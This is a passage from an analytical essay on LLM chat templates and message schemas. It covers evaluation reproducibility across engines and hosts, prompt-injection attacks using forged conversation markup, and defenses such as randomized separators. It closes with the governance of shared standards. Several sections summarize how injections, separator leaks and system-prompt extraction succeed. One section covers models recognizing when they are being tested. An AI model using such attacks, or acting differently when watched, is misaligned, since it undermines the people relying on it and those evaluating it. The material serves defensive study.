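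The scoring method affected results the most. Average accuracy was about 75% in the reference setup, but 31% when answers had to be correct under both scoring methods. It was 60% when they had to be correct across option orders. Four models came first in at least one setup, though two of them did so only once, by one and three questions. Parupudi calls all 26 setups equally defensible, which is debatable because people use chat models by reading what they write, so the probability-based scores are less informative about ordinary use.

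Scores for open and closed models also may not be directly comparable, because evaluators can't always use the same scoring method for both. According to the documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation program, probability-based tasks don't work with APIs that accept only chat messages. On the same benchmark, an evaluator might therefore score an open-weight model on the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, but a closed model on the answer it writes.

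Fine-tuning can make a model especially dependent on its prompt. *Augur* (2026) describes an application in which models recommend one of five actions on a proposed product change. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B scored 73% with the application's own prompt but 0% with a generic one, because it then recommended actions that weren't among the five. The test may have been very small, since 73% is about 8/11 and another score, 54.5%, is about 6/11. Even so, the 0% evidently measures the model's knowledge of the permitted answers more than its judgment of the cases.

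### The same model on different engines

Even when evaluators use the same prompt, template and scoring, the serving engine can change the result. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines against Hugging Face's Transformers library. They used the same hardware, numerical precision and settings, and applied each chat template outside the engine so that all six programs received the same text.

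The largest difference was for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 78.5% with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, and its answers differed on 27% of the questions. Most differences were much smaller, and for the larger Qwen3 models the six programs' GSM8K scores were within half a point of each other. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences to engines' default settings and to optimizations that slightly alter the model's calculations. A different token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

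The models ranked the same across engines in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the exception involved two models with similar scores. Engine differences therefore matter little when one model is far ahead, but the top models on leaderboards often score within a point of each other.

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) let each program prepare its own prompts, as it would in ordinary use. They tested three models of about 1 billion parameters each on six benchmarks. One of the programs, LangChain, used the same model and engine as the baseline but handled the prompt differently. That alone changed Llama-3.2-1B's scores by an average of 4.9 points, almost as much as the 5.5-point change from switching to Ollama. LangChain changed Gemma-3-1B's scores by an average of only 0.2 points, so an evaluator can't correct for such effects by applying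 one adjustment to every model.

### Hosts of gpt-oss

Many companies host the same open-weight models, but a model's benchmark scores can differ between hosts. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b through several hosts on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores over 32 runs of 93.3% for six hosts, 83.3% for Amazon, 80% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI.

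Azure ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so the model reasoned at medium effort when the test specified high. Microsoft updated the engine, and within days Azure also scored 93.3%. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, which probably explains its low score. A customer who saw only the two low scores couldn't have known that one came from a setting and the other probably from a changed model.

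Epoch AI later found a similar fault. Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning setting from the OpenRouter gateway, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Other hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this test. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving the newer GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3, a problem for evaluators who want to publish soon after a release.

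By 2026 the differences had narrowed but not disappeared. *Token Arena* (2026) measured 19 services running gpt-oss-120b and found that their scores varied by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025 and 4.8 points on a broader measure of quality.

### Verifying the hosts of Kimi K2

In response to complaints about how other companies hosted its Kimi models, Moonshot AI published the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API on two measures. Trigger similarity measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The second measure is the share of calls whose arguments fit the tool's definition.

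Because models answer partly at random, even Moonshot's API averaged only 84% similarity with itself on Kimi K2 0905. Moonshot therefore treats similarity above 80% as acceptable. The table gives some of Moonshot's November 2025 results for that model.

| Host or engine | Tool calls | Valid calls | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
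| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |

Both measures are necessary. Groq's calls were all valid, but the model called tools on fewer requests than it did through Moonshot's API.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how one contributor arrived at the vLLM figures. In the first attempt, the model made only 248 tool calls, of which 218 were valid. Three mismatches were responsible. vLLM did not pass on the option that opens the assistant's turn, the template mishandled empty messages, and the parser rejected calls whose identifiers departed slightly from Moonshot's format. After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. The share of calls that were valid actually fell, from 88% to 76%, because the repaired system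 made many more calls. An evaluator who tracked only that share would have concluded that the repairs made things worse.

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not included in the request. Moonshot's API has a component that prevents these errors by restricting the model's output to the available tools. vLLM lacked this component, so Moonshot's perfect score partly reflects its software. This difference could largely determine the results of an agent benchmark. If 24% of calls fail and a task needs ten calls, only about 6% of runs would succeed without retries.

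Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader test, published in April 2026, that adds checks of generation settings, image processing, long answers and coding. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. OpenAI offers a compatibility test for gpt-oss. The evaluation program EvalScope has adopted Moonshot's test of tool calls in *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

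These tests show whether a host's service behaves like the model maker's own, which is useful for reproducing the maker's scores. The maker's service can still have faults, and a host that corrected one would look less faithful.

Another method compares a host's output with what a trusted copy of the model would produce. *DiFR* (2025) applied this to several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each, and found substantial differences. A large difference could mean that the host had compressed the model heavily, or only that it used a different chat template, so the evaluator still has to find the cause.

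### Agents that lose their tools or their reasoning

Agent benchmarks add a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

The scaffold may also convert a model's native format into one less familiar to the model. OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 26%. Mavrin found in the logs that the model had tried 860 times to use a file-editing tool that the scaffold did not offer. Mavrin then tested the smaller gpt-oss-20b with the tools it seemed to expect and with messages in its native Harmony format. It scored 60.4%, close to the 60.7% that OpenAI had published.

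Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Mavrin also didn't test the larger model, which has the 36-point gap. When a run overflowed the context window at high reasoning effort, Mavrin repeated it until the model reached a final message, and it's unclear whether OpenAI did the same. Still, the match makes it hard to read the leaderboard's 26% as a measure of the model's ability.

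Scaffolds can also lower scores by dropping the model's earlier reasoning. Any scaffold that strictly follows the Chat Completions format drops it, because the format has no separate item for reasoning. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API instead.

The Chinese company MiniMax reports a far larger gap on tau-bench, which simulates customer service with tools. The score was 23 points lower with the standard Chat Completions format than with MiniMax's own version. Lost reasoning is a plausible cause, but Epoch AI doesn't identify one, and the two APIs could differ in other ways. Moonshot considers the problem serious enough that its API checks whether callers have returned the model's reasoning correctly.

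Some developers now intend their models to be run with the reasoning kept. An evaluator who removes it from every model for consistency would penalize the models that depend on it most.

### Safety evaluations

All these problems also affect safety tests. Pape and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points when only the engine changed. Durner ran gpt-oss-20b with Transformers on one graphics card and vLLM on another, and found that results on some security tests differed by 10 points or more. Because the hardware also changed, the engine may not be responsible for the whole difference.

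The template can also affect whether a model appears to know it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well a model's internal state distinguishes test questions from ordinary use. For gpt-oss-20b, the signal was much stronger with Hugging Face's default template than with two alternatives, one of them an imitation of Harmony. A researcher who used an alternative would have underestimated how readily the deployed model can recognize a test. Altered formats can also weaken refusals, so an approximate template could make a model look safer on evaluation awareness but less safe on refusals.

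#### How evaluation programs handle templates

lm-evaluation-harness leaves the chat template off unless the evaluator adds an option to the command. When the option is on, the program also turns any worked examples into earlier turns of the conversation, as if the user had asked each question and the model had answered it. A separate setting keeps the examples in a single message. Two evaluators can therefore both say that they used the template and still give the model different conversations. The program does help with record-keeping. An error log in *Are instruction models evaluated with chat template?* shows that it computes a hash of the template, a short fingerprint that changes if the template does.

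The program can also write the beginning of the model's answer, for example "The answer is:". This makes answers easier to score, but it is a form of prefilling, which Claude Fable 5.2 rejects. An evaluator who includes that model has to either drop the prefix for every model or accept that Claude Fable 5.2 answered under different conditions.

Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives evaluators one interface for testing models from many vendors. Epoch AI warns that any such layer can introduce its own bugs. Vendors still apply their own templates to the models they host, so a common interface does not guarantee that two vendors' models receive equivalent conversations.

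#### Tests across companies

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own models better.

Differences between the companies' APIs also limited what they could compare. OpenAI could test whether Claude followed system instructions over a user's, but it could not directly test a conflict between a system message and a developer message because Anthropic's schema had no developer role. If an evaluator converts such a test to fit another company's schema, a difference in the models' results could come from their training or from the conversion.

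### What an evaluation should report

Pape and colleagues surveyed more than 35,000 machine learning papers and found that authors rarely specify the engine and related software. They identified 200 engines, so a reader can't safely guess which one an evaluator used. Masoudian and colleagues recommend disclosing the engine, its version and all generation settings. Those details would have exposed Azure's fault but not a missing template or a parser that lost tool calls.

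*Ambient LLMs* (2026) shows that fuller reporting is practical. It names the chat template, notes that the template includes a default system prompt, lists which tasks used it and which used plain text, and gives the exact commands. For each task, it states the number of worked examples, the length limit and the scoring rule.

At a minimum, an evaluation should report:

- the exact model version and numerical precision, and either the engine and its version or the host and the date of the test;
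- the chat template, identified by a file or hash, and the complete system prompt, including any text that the template adds;
- the API or message schema, and for agents, the scaffold and tool definitions;
- whether the model kept its earlier reasoning between tool calls;
- the reasoning level, sampling settings and length limit;
- the parser and scoring rule, with separate counts of wrong answers, refusals, outputs that failed to parse and server errors;
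- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score;
- how many formats the evaluator tried before choosing one.

For an open-weight model, the evaluator should also publish at least one complete conversation as the model received it, preferably as token IDs, because different token sequences can look identical as text. Only the vendor can supply that record for a closed model. An outside evaluator can still publish the messages sent and the raw response, and should state that the template and parser are unknown.

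## The arguments for and against a common format

If every model used the same format, evaluators would have less to report and operators would have fewer chances to make mistakes. How much anyone would gain or lose depends on whether the standard covers the message schema, which applications use, or the token markup, which models learn. A common chat template is hardly a separate option, since models can share a template only if they learned the same markup.

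### Fewer mismatches

The case for common markup starts with the claims that models work worse and may refuse less when they receive the wrong markers, and that people send the wrong markers because they have to support so many formats. There is good evidence for both. Vicuna gave ten times as many harmful answers in ChatML as in its own template, and vLLM lost most of Kimi K2's tool calls until a contributor repaired the template. A common schema would not have prevented either failure, because both arose after the application had sent its messages.

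Common markup would not remove every mismatch. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both use ChatML, but their templates handle a missing system message differently. A model can also write a tool call that differs slightly from the format it learned.

Developers could instead train models to handle many formats. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes training on nine combinations of three ways to present tools (JSON, XML and Markdown) and three ways to write tool calls. The developers wanted the model to learn what tools are for instead of memorizing one syntax. They then chose Markdown as the default for presenting tools because it used about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on their data. A standard that required JSON would have ruled out that saving. However, training on nine combinations does not guarantee that a model can handle a new one, and the training varied the tool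 formats but not the markers between turns.

### Defenses and audits built once

Security work on formats has to be repeated for each model family, because each has its own control tokens to protect and its own templates to review. With common markup, one published list of control tokens and one test could catch any token that a developer had failed to register as special. Tampered templates would also be easier to spot if most models used the same few official ones.

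But a single defense can work across different formats. The tokenizer that Yang and colleagues propose finds the control tokens by examining a template's output, so it needs no special code for each model family. They used one implementation for all five families in their experiments. llama.cpp uses the same principle to derive a parser from a template.

With a common format, auditors could reuse the same tests across models, but they would still need to run them on each one. Models learn different things from their training, so one model's resistance to a forged turn is weak evidence of another's, even if both use the same markers.

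### Hidden costs and lock-in

Asimov's Addendum, the newsletter of the AI Disclosures Project, argues for a common template on the grounds that vendors' undocumented templates cost developers money and discourage them from switching models.

A setting's position in the template affects cost because it determines how much cached computation can't be reused when the setting changes. With Harmony, a developer who lowers the reasoning level late in a long conversation to save money could pay up to ten times as much for the input.

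According to the lock-in argument, developers have to learn how each model's template handles caching, structured output and tool calls to get the most from the model. If templates differ and vendors don't explain them, changing models takes more work, and vendors face less competition. Asimov's Addendum calls Hugging Face's practice of shipping templates with models a "band-aid", because it lets people run a model correctly but leaves the differences between templates in place. It proposes that vendors first publish their complete templates, including how they handle system messages, tool calls, images and reasoning, and then agree on an extensible standard. As evidence that vendors can agree, it cites the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's widely adopted standard for connecting applications to tools.

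This is a better argument for documentation than for a common template. If every vendor adopted Harmony, every vendor's customers would pay extra for changing the reasoning level late in a conversation. They would at least know about the extra charge, but a sentence in the documentation would be enough for that. Asimov's Addendum itself notes that Anthropic, which doesn't publish its template, warns developers that changing the thinking length invalidates the cache.

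Hosted vendors apply their own templates, so a developer who switches vendors mainly has to adapt the code that sends messages and reads replies to the new schema. OpenAI's announcement *Open Responses for the Open Source Community* promises that developers can build "without being locked into a single provider". A common schema can only partly achieve this. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that services with OpenAI-compatible APIs still differ in their model names, capabilities and limits. A developer who switches during a conversation also loses any reasoning that the old vendor encrypted.

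Differences between schemas may matter less as AI agents take over the work of connecting systems, which *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) predicts they will do at scale. An agent can write an adapter between two documented schemas, but it can't look up a template that the vendor keeps private. Publishing templates would therefore remain useful even if adapters took almost no effort to write.

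### The monoculture argument

The main security argument against common markup comes from an older debate about software. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because if most computers run the same software, one attack can work on most of them.

For conversation formats, the argument has two premises:

1. An injection with imitated markup usually works better the more closely it resembles the target's own markup, as the ChatInject experiments found on AgentDojo.
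2. If every model used the same markup, one imitation would match them all.

If all models used the same markup, an attacker could write a single web page that worked against many agents, without finding out which model each one used. This argument doesn't apply to a common schema, because an attacker who controls a web page controls the text inside a message, and the server converts the surrounding JSON into the model's own markup.

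The second premise is true by definition, but it matters only if today's variety actually slows attackers down. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found the analysis in the 2003 report, which he had co-written, too simple. Farmers in South America protected their potato crop by growing hundreds of varieties, but Schneier thought that two operating systems were little better than one. Conversation formats are closer to the operating systems, because a few families cover most open-weight models, their markup is public, and many already share ChatML. An attacker could prepare a version of the same attack for each format.

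Schneier also noted that computers running the same software still differ in other ways. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it could have infected, because the rest had different firewalls, updates and settings. Models with the same markup likewise would differ in their training, and the applications around them would differ in their detectors and limits on tools. Variety can even weaken a system, since an attacker may need to defeat only its weakest part. For example, a company that passes messages among five different models is more likely to include a vulnerable one than a company that uses a single model.

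#### Three kinds of attack

Birman and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, describe the trade-off more precisely. They report on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, which considered three kinds of attack separately. Uniform software helps against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can prepare one good configuration. It makes attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging, because every machine has the same flaw. It does not stop attacks that exploit misplaced trust between machines.

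A common conversation format would probably have similar effects. It would reduce configuration errors, such as a wrong template or an unregistered control token, but a flaw in a shared tokenizer or parser would affect more systems. A common format would not stop a model from obeying a plainly worded instruction in an email. The evidence on formats favors standardization because it consists largely of configuration errors, but attackers would have more reason to look for shared flaws once those errors were gone. Birman and Schneider expected the same shift on desktops. They still advised the Air Force to standardize, and to add artificial diversity, such as randomizing where programs store things in memory.

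#### Monoculture without a common format

Research on algorithmic monoculture describes a different danger, one that doesn't require an attack. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show mathematically that when many decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's old method. The result doesn't carry over directly to formats, because a format makes no decisions, and two models that share one can still judge an applicant differently.

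Shared training is more likely than a shared format to make models fail alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained on the same data appeared to produce more uniform outcomes, and warned of widespread failures if many applications relied on a few models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured shared vulnerability by estimating how many different attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. Compromising all eight models, which came from five providers, took an average of 5.4 attacks. After the researchers fine-tuned them all on DeepSeek-R1's output, the average fell to 4.1, and further training on Claude Opus 4.6's output reduced it to 3.8.

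In another group of ten small models, this shared robustness fell by 15% while the models' average individual robustness fell by only about 5%. Testing each model separately would have missed most of the change. Using different markup does not prevent this kind of monoculture. Researchers could use the same measure to test the argument about formats by training one group of models with common markup and a matching group with different markup, then counting the attacks needed against each group.

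### Secret markup

Vendors of closed models could argue that unpublished markup is harder to forge. This conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about its design except a key. Designers can replace a stolen key far more easily than a whole design.

Keeping a format's markers secret is a poor way to secure a model, because everyone who uses the model depends on the same markers and the maker can't change them without more training. An attacker may not need the exact markers, since imitations based on published formats worked against GPT-4o and Grok-3. Secrecy may delay some attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the template or predicting its costs.

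Researchers who design defenses often assume that the attacker knows the format. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), for example, gives the attacker full knowledge of the prompt format and of the special tokens that form the defense. This assumption matters because attackers can adapt to a defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defenses had reported near-zero attack success rates.

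Public markers can still protect a model if training gives them a role that an imitation lacks. *LTBD* (2026) describes a model with learned delimiters around trusted and untrusted text. An attacker who knew all the delimiters did almost no better by forging them than with a plain injection. However, the developers trained the defense on the same five types of forgery they used in the test, so a new type might work better.

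### Markers that change

Random markers are a compromise in which everyone knows the design but each application or request has its own key. This idea has worked for databases. *SQLrand*, by Boyd and Keromytis, protects a website by adding a random number to every SQL keyword in the site's own commands. An attacker's injected command lacks the number, so the database rejects it. *On The General Applicability of Instruction-Set Randomization*, by Boyd, Kc and colleagues, extends the method to other kinds of code and explicitly bases it on Kerckhoffs's principle.

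Control tokens are hard to randomize because they work only if the model was trained on them. Researchers have instead put random strings of ordinary text around untrusted content and told the model what the strings mean. Any application developer can do this.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose a pair of separators at random from a prepared list for each request. Their analysis shows how much the randomness contributes. Suppose the attacker knows all *n* pairs on the list, always succeeds after guessing the right one, and succeeds with probability *p* after guessing wrong. The overall success rate is then:

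1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *p*

With 100 pairs and a *p* of 5%, the rate is 5.95%, and even with unlimited pairs it would be 5%. More pairs make lucky guesses less likely, but most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that work even when the attacker doesn't know the separator. In tests on four models, the attack success rate ranged from 1.83% for GPT-3.5 to 8.17% for Llama 3.

A fixed list is also vulnerable because an attacker can later reuse any separator that the model repeats in its answer. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) therefore generates a new pair of separators for every request. Against one attack, which combined disguised spelling with an urgent tone, this reduced the success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop from 45% to 38% could have been due to chance.

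Unpredictability does not easily explain even the large drop. The attack used the same text every time, and the model never revealed a separator during those trials, so the attacker wasn't exploiting a known separator in either condition. The new separators may have marked the boundary more clearly. When another attack asked the model to repeat its separators, the model complied every time. Using new separators for each request makes such a leak useless later, but it doesn't prevent the leak or keep other instructions private. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) notes that a model may still reveal its system instructions when asked to encode or reformat them.

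SQLrand's database stops when it meets a command without the right key, but a language model does not. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, try to restore that strict check. They argue that random tags alone leave the model with contradictory orders, because the developer tells it to ignore instructions in the data and the attacker tells it to ignore the developer. Their method has the model answer both the user and any injected instruction, but put the answer to the user inside a secret tag that changes with each query. Ordinary software then discards everything outside that tag. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The method still relies on the model to put the right answer inside the tag, and newer attacks may be better at confusing the model.

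None of these methods requires different markup for each model family. A common format could include a random key that each application generates for itself, much as the Air Force workshop recommended adding randomness to uniform desktops.

### Freezing a design too early

Models gain abilities that their formats were not designed to handle, and a standard that many companies rely on is slow to change. If ChatML had become a binding standard in 2023, model makers would have had to wait for a revision or violate the standard to add features it lacked. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) credits the diversity of approaches with rapid progress but acknowledges that this diversity made systems harder to combine.

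A standard that defined roles only by the markers around a message could not describe some improvements. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a defense that marks data by rotating the numbers that represent each token inside the model.

Supporters of a standard can answer that it can include version numbers and room for extensions. This works reasonably well for a schema. Open Responses added a label for commentary and final answers about three months after its launch, and a server can translate the new field for models that have never seen it. New markup is harder to introduce because models need more training to use it. The risk of freezing a weak design is therefore a serious objection to common markup, but much less so to a common schema.

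### A standard based on one vendor's API

Open Responses has already been criticized as favoring OpenAI. The project now belongs to the Linux Foundation, but its *Technical Charter* (2026), adopted on October 21, still describes the specification as "built on the OpenAI Responses API".

The practical reply is that many companies had already copied OpenAI's APIs, so a neutral design would have forced more people to rewrite their software. This justifies the starting point, but it doesn't ensure that later versions will suit other vendors equally well. Basing common markup on one vendor's design would be more unfair than basing a common API on it, because competitors would have to retrain their models to comply and that vendor would not.

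### Two thought experiments

A common format could standardize the markup or the schema. In the first case, every model would adopt identical markup and be retrained on it, but each vendor would keep its own schema. If makers replaced their templates without retraining, most models would receive markers they had never seen, and some would probably lose many of their refusals, as Vicuna did. In the second case, every model would keep its current markup, and every server would accept the same schema.

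| Failure | Identical markup | One schema, different markup |
|---|---|---|
| An operator uses another family's markers | Disappears | Remains |
| A template adds unexpected text or drops reasoning | Remains | Remains |
| A parser misses a tool call | Becomes rarer | Remains |
| Developers must rewrite code to change vendors | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| A gateway reverses the priority of two instructions | Remains | Disappears if the schema ranks roles |
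| Typed text becomes a control token | Remains, but one test can detect it | Remains |
| Tools weaken a model's refusals | Remains | Remains |
| A model obeys a plainly worded injection | Remains | Remains |

If every model used the same markup, an attacker could use one forged turn against all of them, and a bug in a shared parser could affect them all at once. When a new feature needed structure that the standard lacked, makers would have to either delay the feature or train the model on private markers, which would fragment the formats again.

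A single schema creates a new danger by making models look more interchangeable than they are. A developer could replace gpt-oss with Gemma 3 by changing one name in the request. The server would accept the same system message, but Gemma 3's template would merge it with the user's text, so the message would lose its higher rank. The application would keep working, and the developer would have less reason than before to read the new model's documentation. A schema could reduce this risk by requiring servers to report how they render each role, which Open Responses leaves to the server.

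## Who should govern conversation formats

After OpenAI stopped documenting ChatML, makers of open-weight models extended it in their own ways, and nobody had the authority to say which extensions were correct. A common message schema would need a more durable maintainer, and so would any rule requiring vendors to publish their templates. Governing a format involves five tasks:

1. writing the specification;
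2. approving changes to it;
3. testing whether software follows it;
4. handling reports of security flaws;
5. deciding whose proposals and objections count.

Suppose a researcher finds that several gateways reverse the priority of system and developer instructions when they convert conversations between vendors' schemas. The researcher needs a private way to report this, because the flaw lets a developer override a host's safety limits. Someone then has to write a rule that ranks the roles, and someone has to approve it even if one vendor's API ranks instructions differently. The rule also needs a test that detects servers that don't follow it. The fifth task determines whether anyone has to listen to the researcher, who may not sell a model or run a server.

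### Vendors and their own formats

A single vendor can write and approve a change faster than a committee can. When Anthropic withdrew prefilling, it removed one way for any user of its API to steer Claude toward harmful answers, without needing a competitor's consent. But a vendor can lose interest just as quickly, as OpenAI did with ChatML.

Vendors also test their own formats, as OpenAI does with Harmony and Moonshot with Kimi. Customers can report faults these tests miss, but the vendor decides how to respond.

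Each vendor is the natural authority on its own markup because only the vendor can retrain the model. But it doesn't have that authority over conversion between its schema and a competitor's, where the flaw the researcher found arises.

### Hugging Face and chat templates

Hugging Face comes closest to governing chat templates. It decided how to store them with a model, and it runs the repository from which most people download them. Its Transformers library also serves as an unofficial specification, since developers of other engines try to reproduce its behavior. The newer response templates are closer to a proper specification because they have version numbers.

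Hugging Face has done less about security, and it declined to treat the display problem that Fogel reported as a vulnerability. It could refuse templates with syntax errors, display the template inside every GGUF file and mark templates that match the model maker's original, all without asking any model maker to change its markup. These checks would give Hugging Face more power over what others publish, but it already scans uploads for malware, and a "differs from the original" label would not stop anyone from publishing a repaired template.

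### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) on December 9, 2025. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data. Block, a payments company, contributed the agent goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

On October 22, 2026, OpenAI also contributed Open Responses, and Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba each contributed a project, bringing the total to ten. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, described its job as building shared standards "with no single company controlling the outcome". None of the ten projects listed by the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) defines chat templates or token markup.

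#### What membership buys

The foundation has four levels of membership.

| Level | Dues | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 to $370,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 to $220,000 | A share in one elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $95,000, depending mostly on company size | Can nominate people to committees |
| Associate | Free for approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

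The foundation limits Platinum membership to eight organizations and has no places left. The founding eight were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. As Platinum members, Anthropic and Google have board seats at the foundation that hosts Open Responses, although neither appears among the project's backers. Hugging Face joined as a Silver member.

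*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) explains that each Platinum member also has a representative on the Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings. The board has created seven working groups open to members at every level, including one on security and privacy. Nalley chairs the board and works at AWS.

Safety organizations can join the foundation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, was among the 79 new Silver members in February 2026. By May the foundation had 190 members, and the newest included national laboratories, government agencies and universities. But *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), a post on the foundation's blog, reports that members with strong views on standards had found the route to contributing "foggy".

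The Open Responses specification has its own steering committee, and the board and the Technical Committee don't write it. Platinum dues buy influence over the foundation's strategy and which projects it accepts, but not a vote on whether system instructions outrank developer instructions.

#### The Open Responses charter

The charter that Open Responses adopted on October 21, 2026, puts a Technical Steering Committee in charge of all technical decisions. The committee's first voting members are the project's maintainers, the contributors who have permission to change files in its repository. Each has one vote. The charter refers to the repository's CONTRIBUTING file instead of naming them. The companies on the project's website have no votes as companies.

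On a committee with ten voting members, five must attend a meeting before it can decide anything. A majority of those present is enough, so three people could approve a change to the specification. An electronic vote would need six, a majority of the whole committee. Amending the charter would take seven votes, to reach two-thirds of the committee, and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project's trademarks.

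A majority can also appoint and remove maintainers. The charter doesn't limit how many voting members may work for one company, so a company that employed six of the ten could control the specification and the membership of the committee. The main protection against this is transparency, since the charter requires the project to make its discussions and decisions public. The project must also admit participants regardless of competitive interests. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and license new code under terms that let anyone reuse it, so dissatisfied members could continue the project under another name.

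This arrangement solves the problem that left ChatML without a maintainer. If OpenAI lost interest in Open Responses, the other maintainers could keep publishing new versions under the same name.

The charter is weaker on security reports. It lists "security issue reporting policies" among matters the committee may handle, but it doesn't require a policy or set a deadline for responding to reports. In late January 2026, an index of open-source projects listed a description, contribution rules and a license for the repository, but no security policy.

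#### Researchers, evaluators and users

The charter has no seats for safety researchers, evaluators or users. Anyone can contribute code or documentation and may then become a maintainer if the committee agrees. This route suits an engineer who works on the specification every week for a company that runs a gateway, but not an evaluator who finds one serious flaw while testing 20 APIs or a person whose agent sent money to the wrong account.

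In explaining why the project joined the foundation, Jones names model providers and AI developers as the two groups that need a voice. Both have commercial reasons to want requests to work everywhere. They have less reason to ask for an error when a server can't preserve a safety instruction, because an error looks to customers like a broken product.

The committee could include people from other groups without amending the charter. It may change how voting members are selected, if it documents the method in the CONTRIBUTING file, and it may create subcommittees. For example, it could reserve two seats for evaluators or require a security group to review any change to roles. But the same power would also let it reduce the number of people who can vote.

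### The Model Context Protocol as a precedent

MCP is further along in this process than Open Responses. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and within about a year developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools or data to a model. The project introduced formal governance on July 31, 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anyone can now submit a written proposal for a change on GitHub, but a maintainer has to sponsor it.

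MCP gives its leaders more power than Open Responses does, according to its governance rules.

| Question | Open Responses | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes? | The steering committee, with one vote each | Core Maintainers, but a Lead Maintainer can veto any decision |
| Who chooses the decision-makers? | A majority of the committee | Lead Maintainers appoint or approve Core Maintainers |
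| Who can propose new governance rules? | The charter sets no limit | Only Lead Maintainers |
| Who approves new governance rules? | Two-thirds of the committee, and LF Projects | Two-thirds of Core Maintainers, and LF Projects |
| Does a company have a reserved seat? | No | No |

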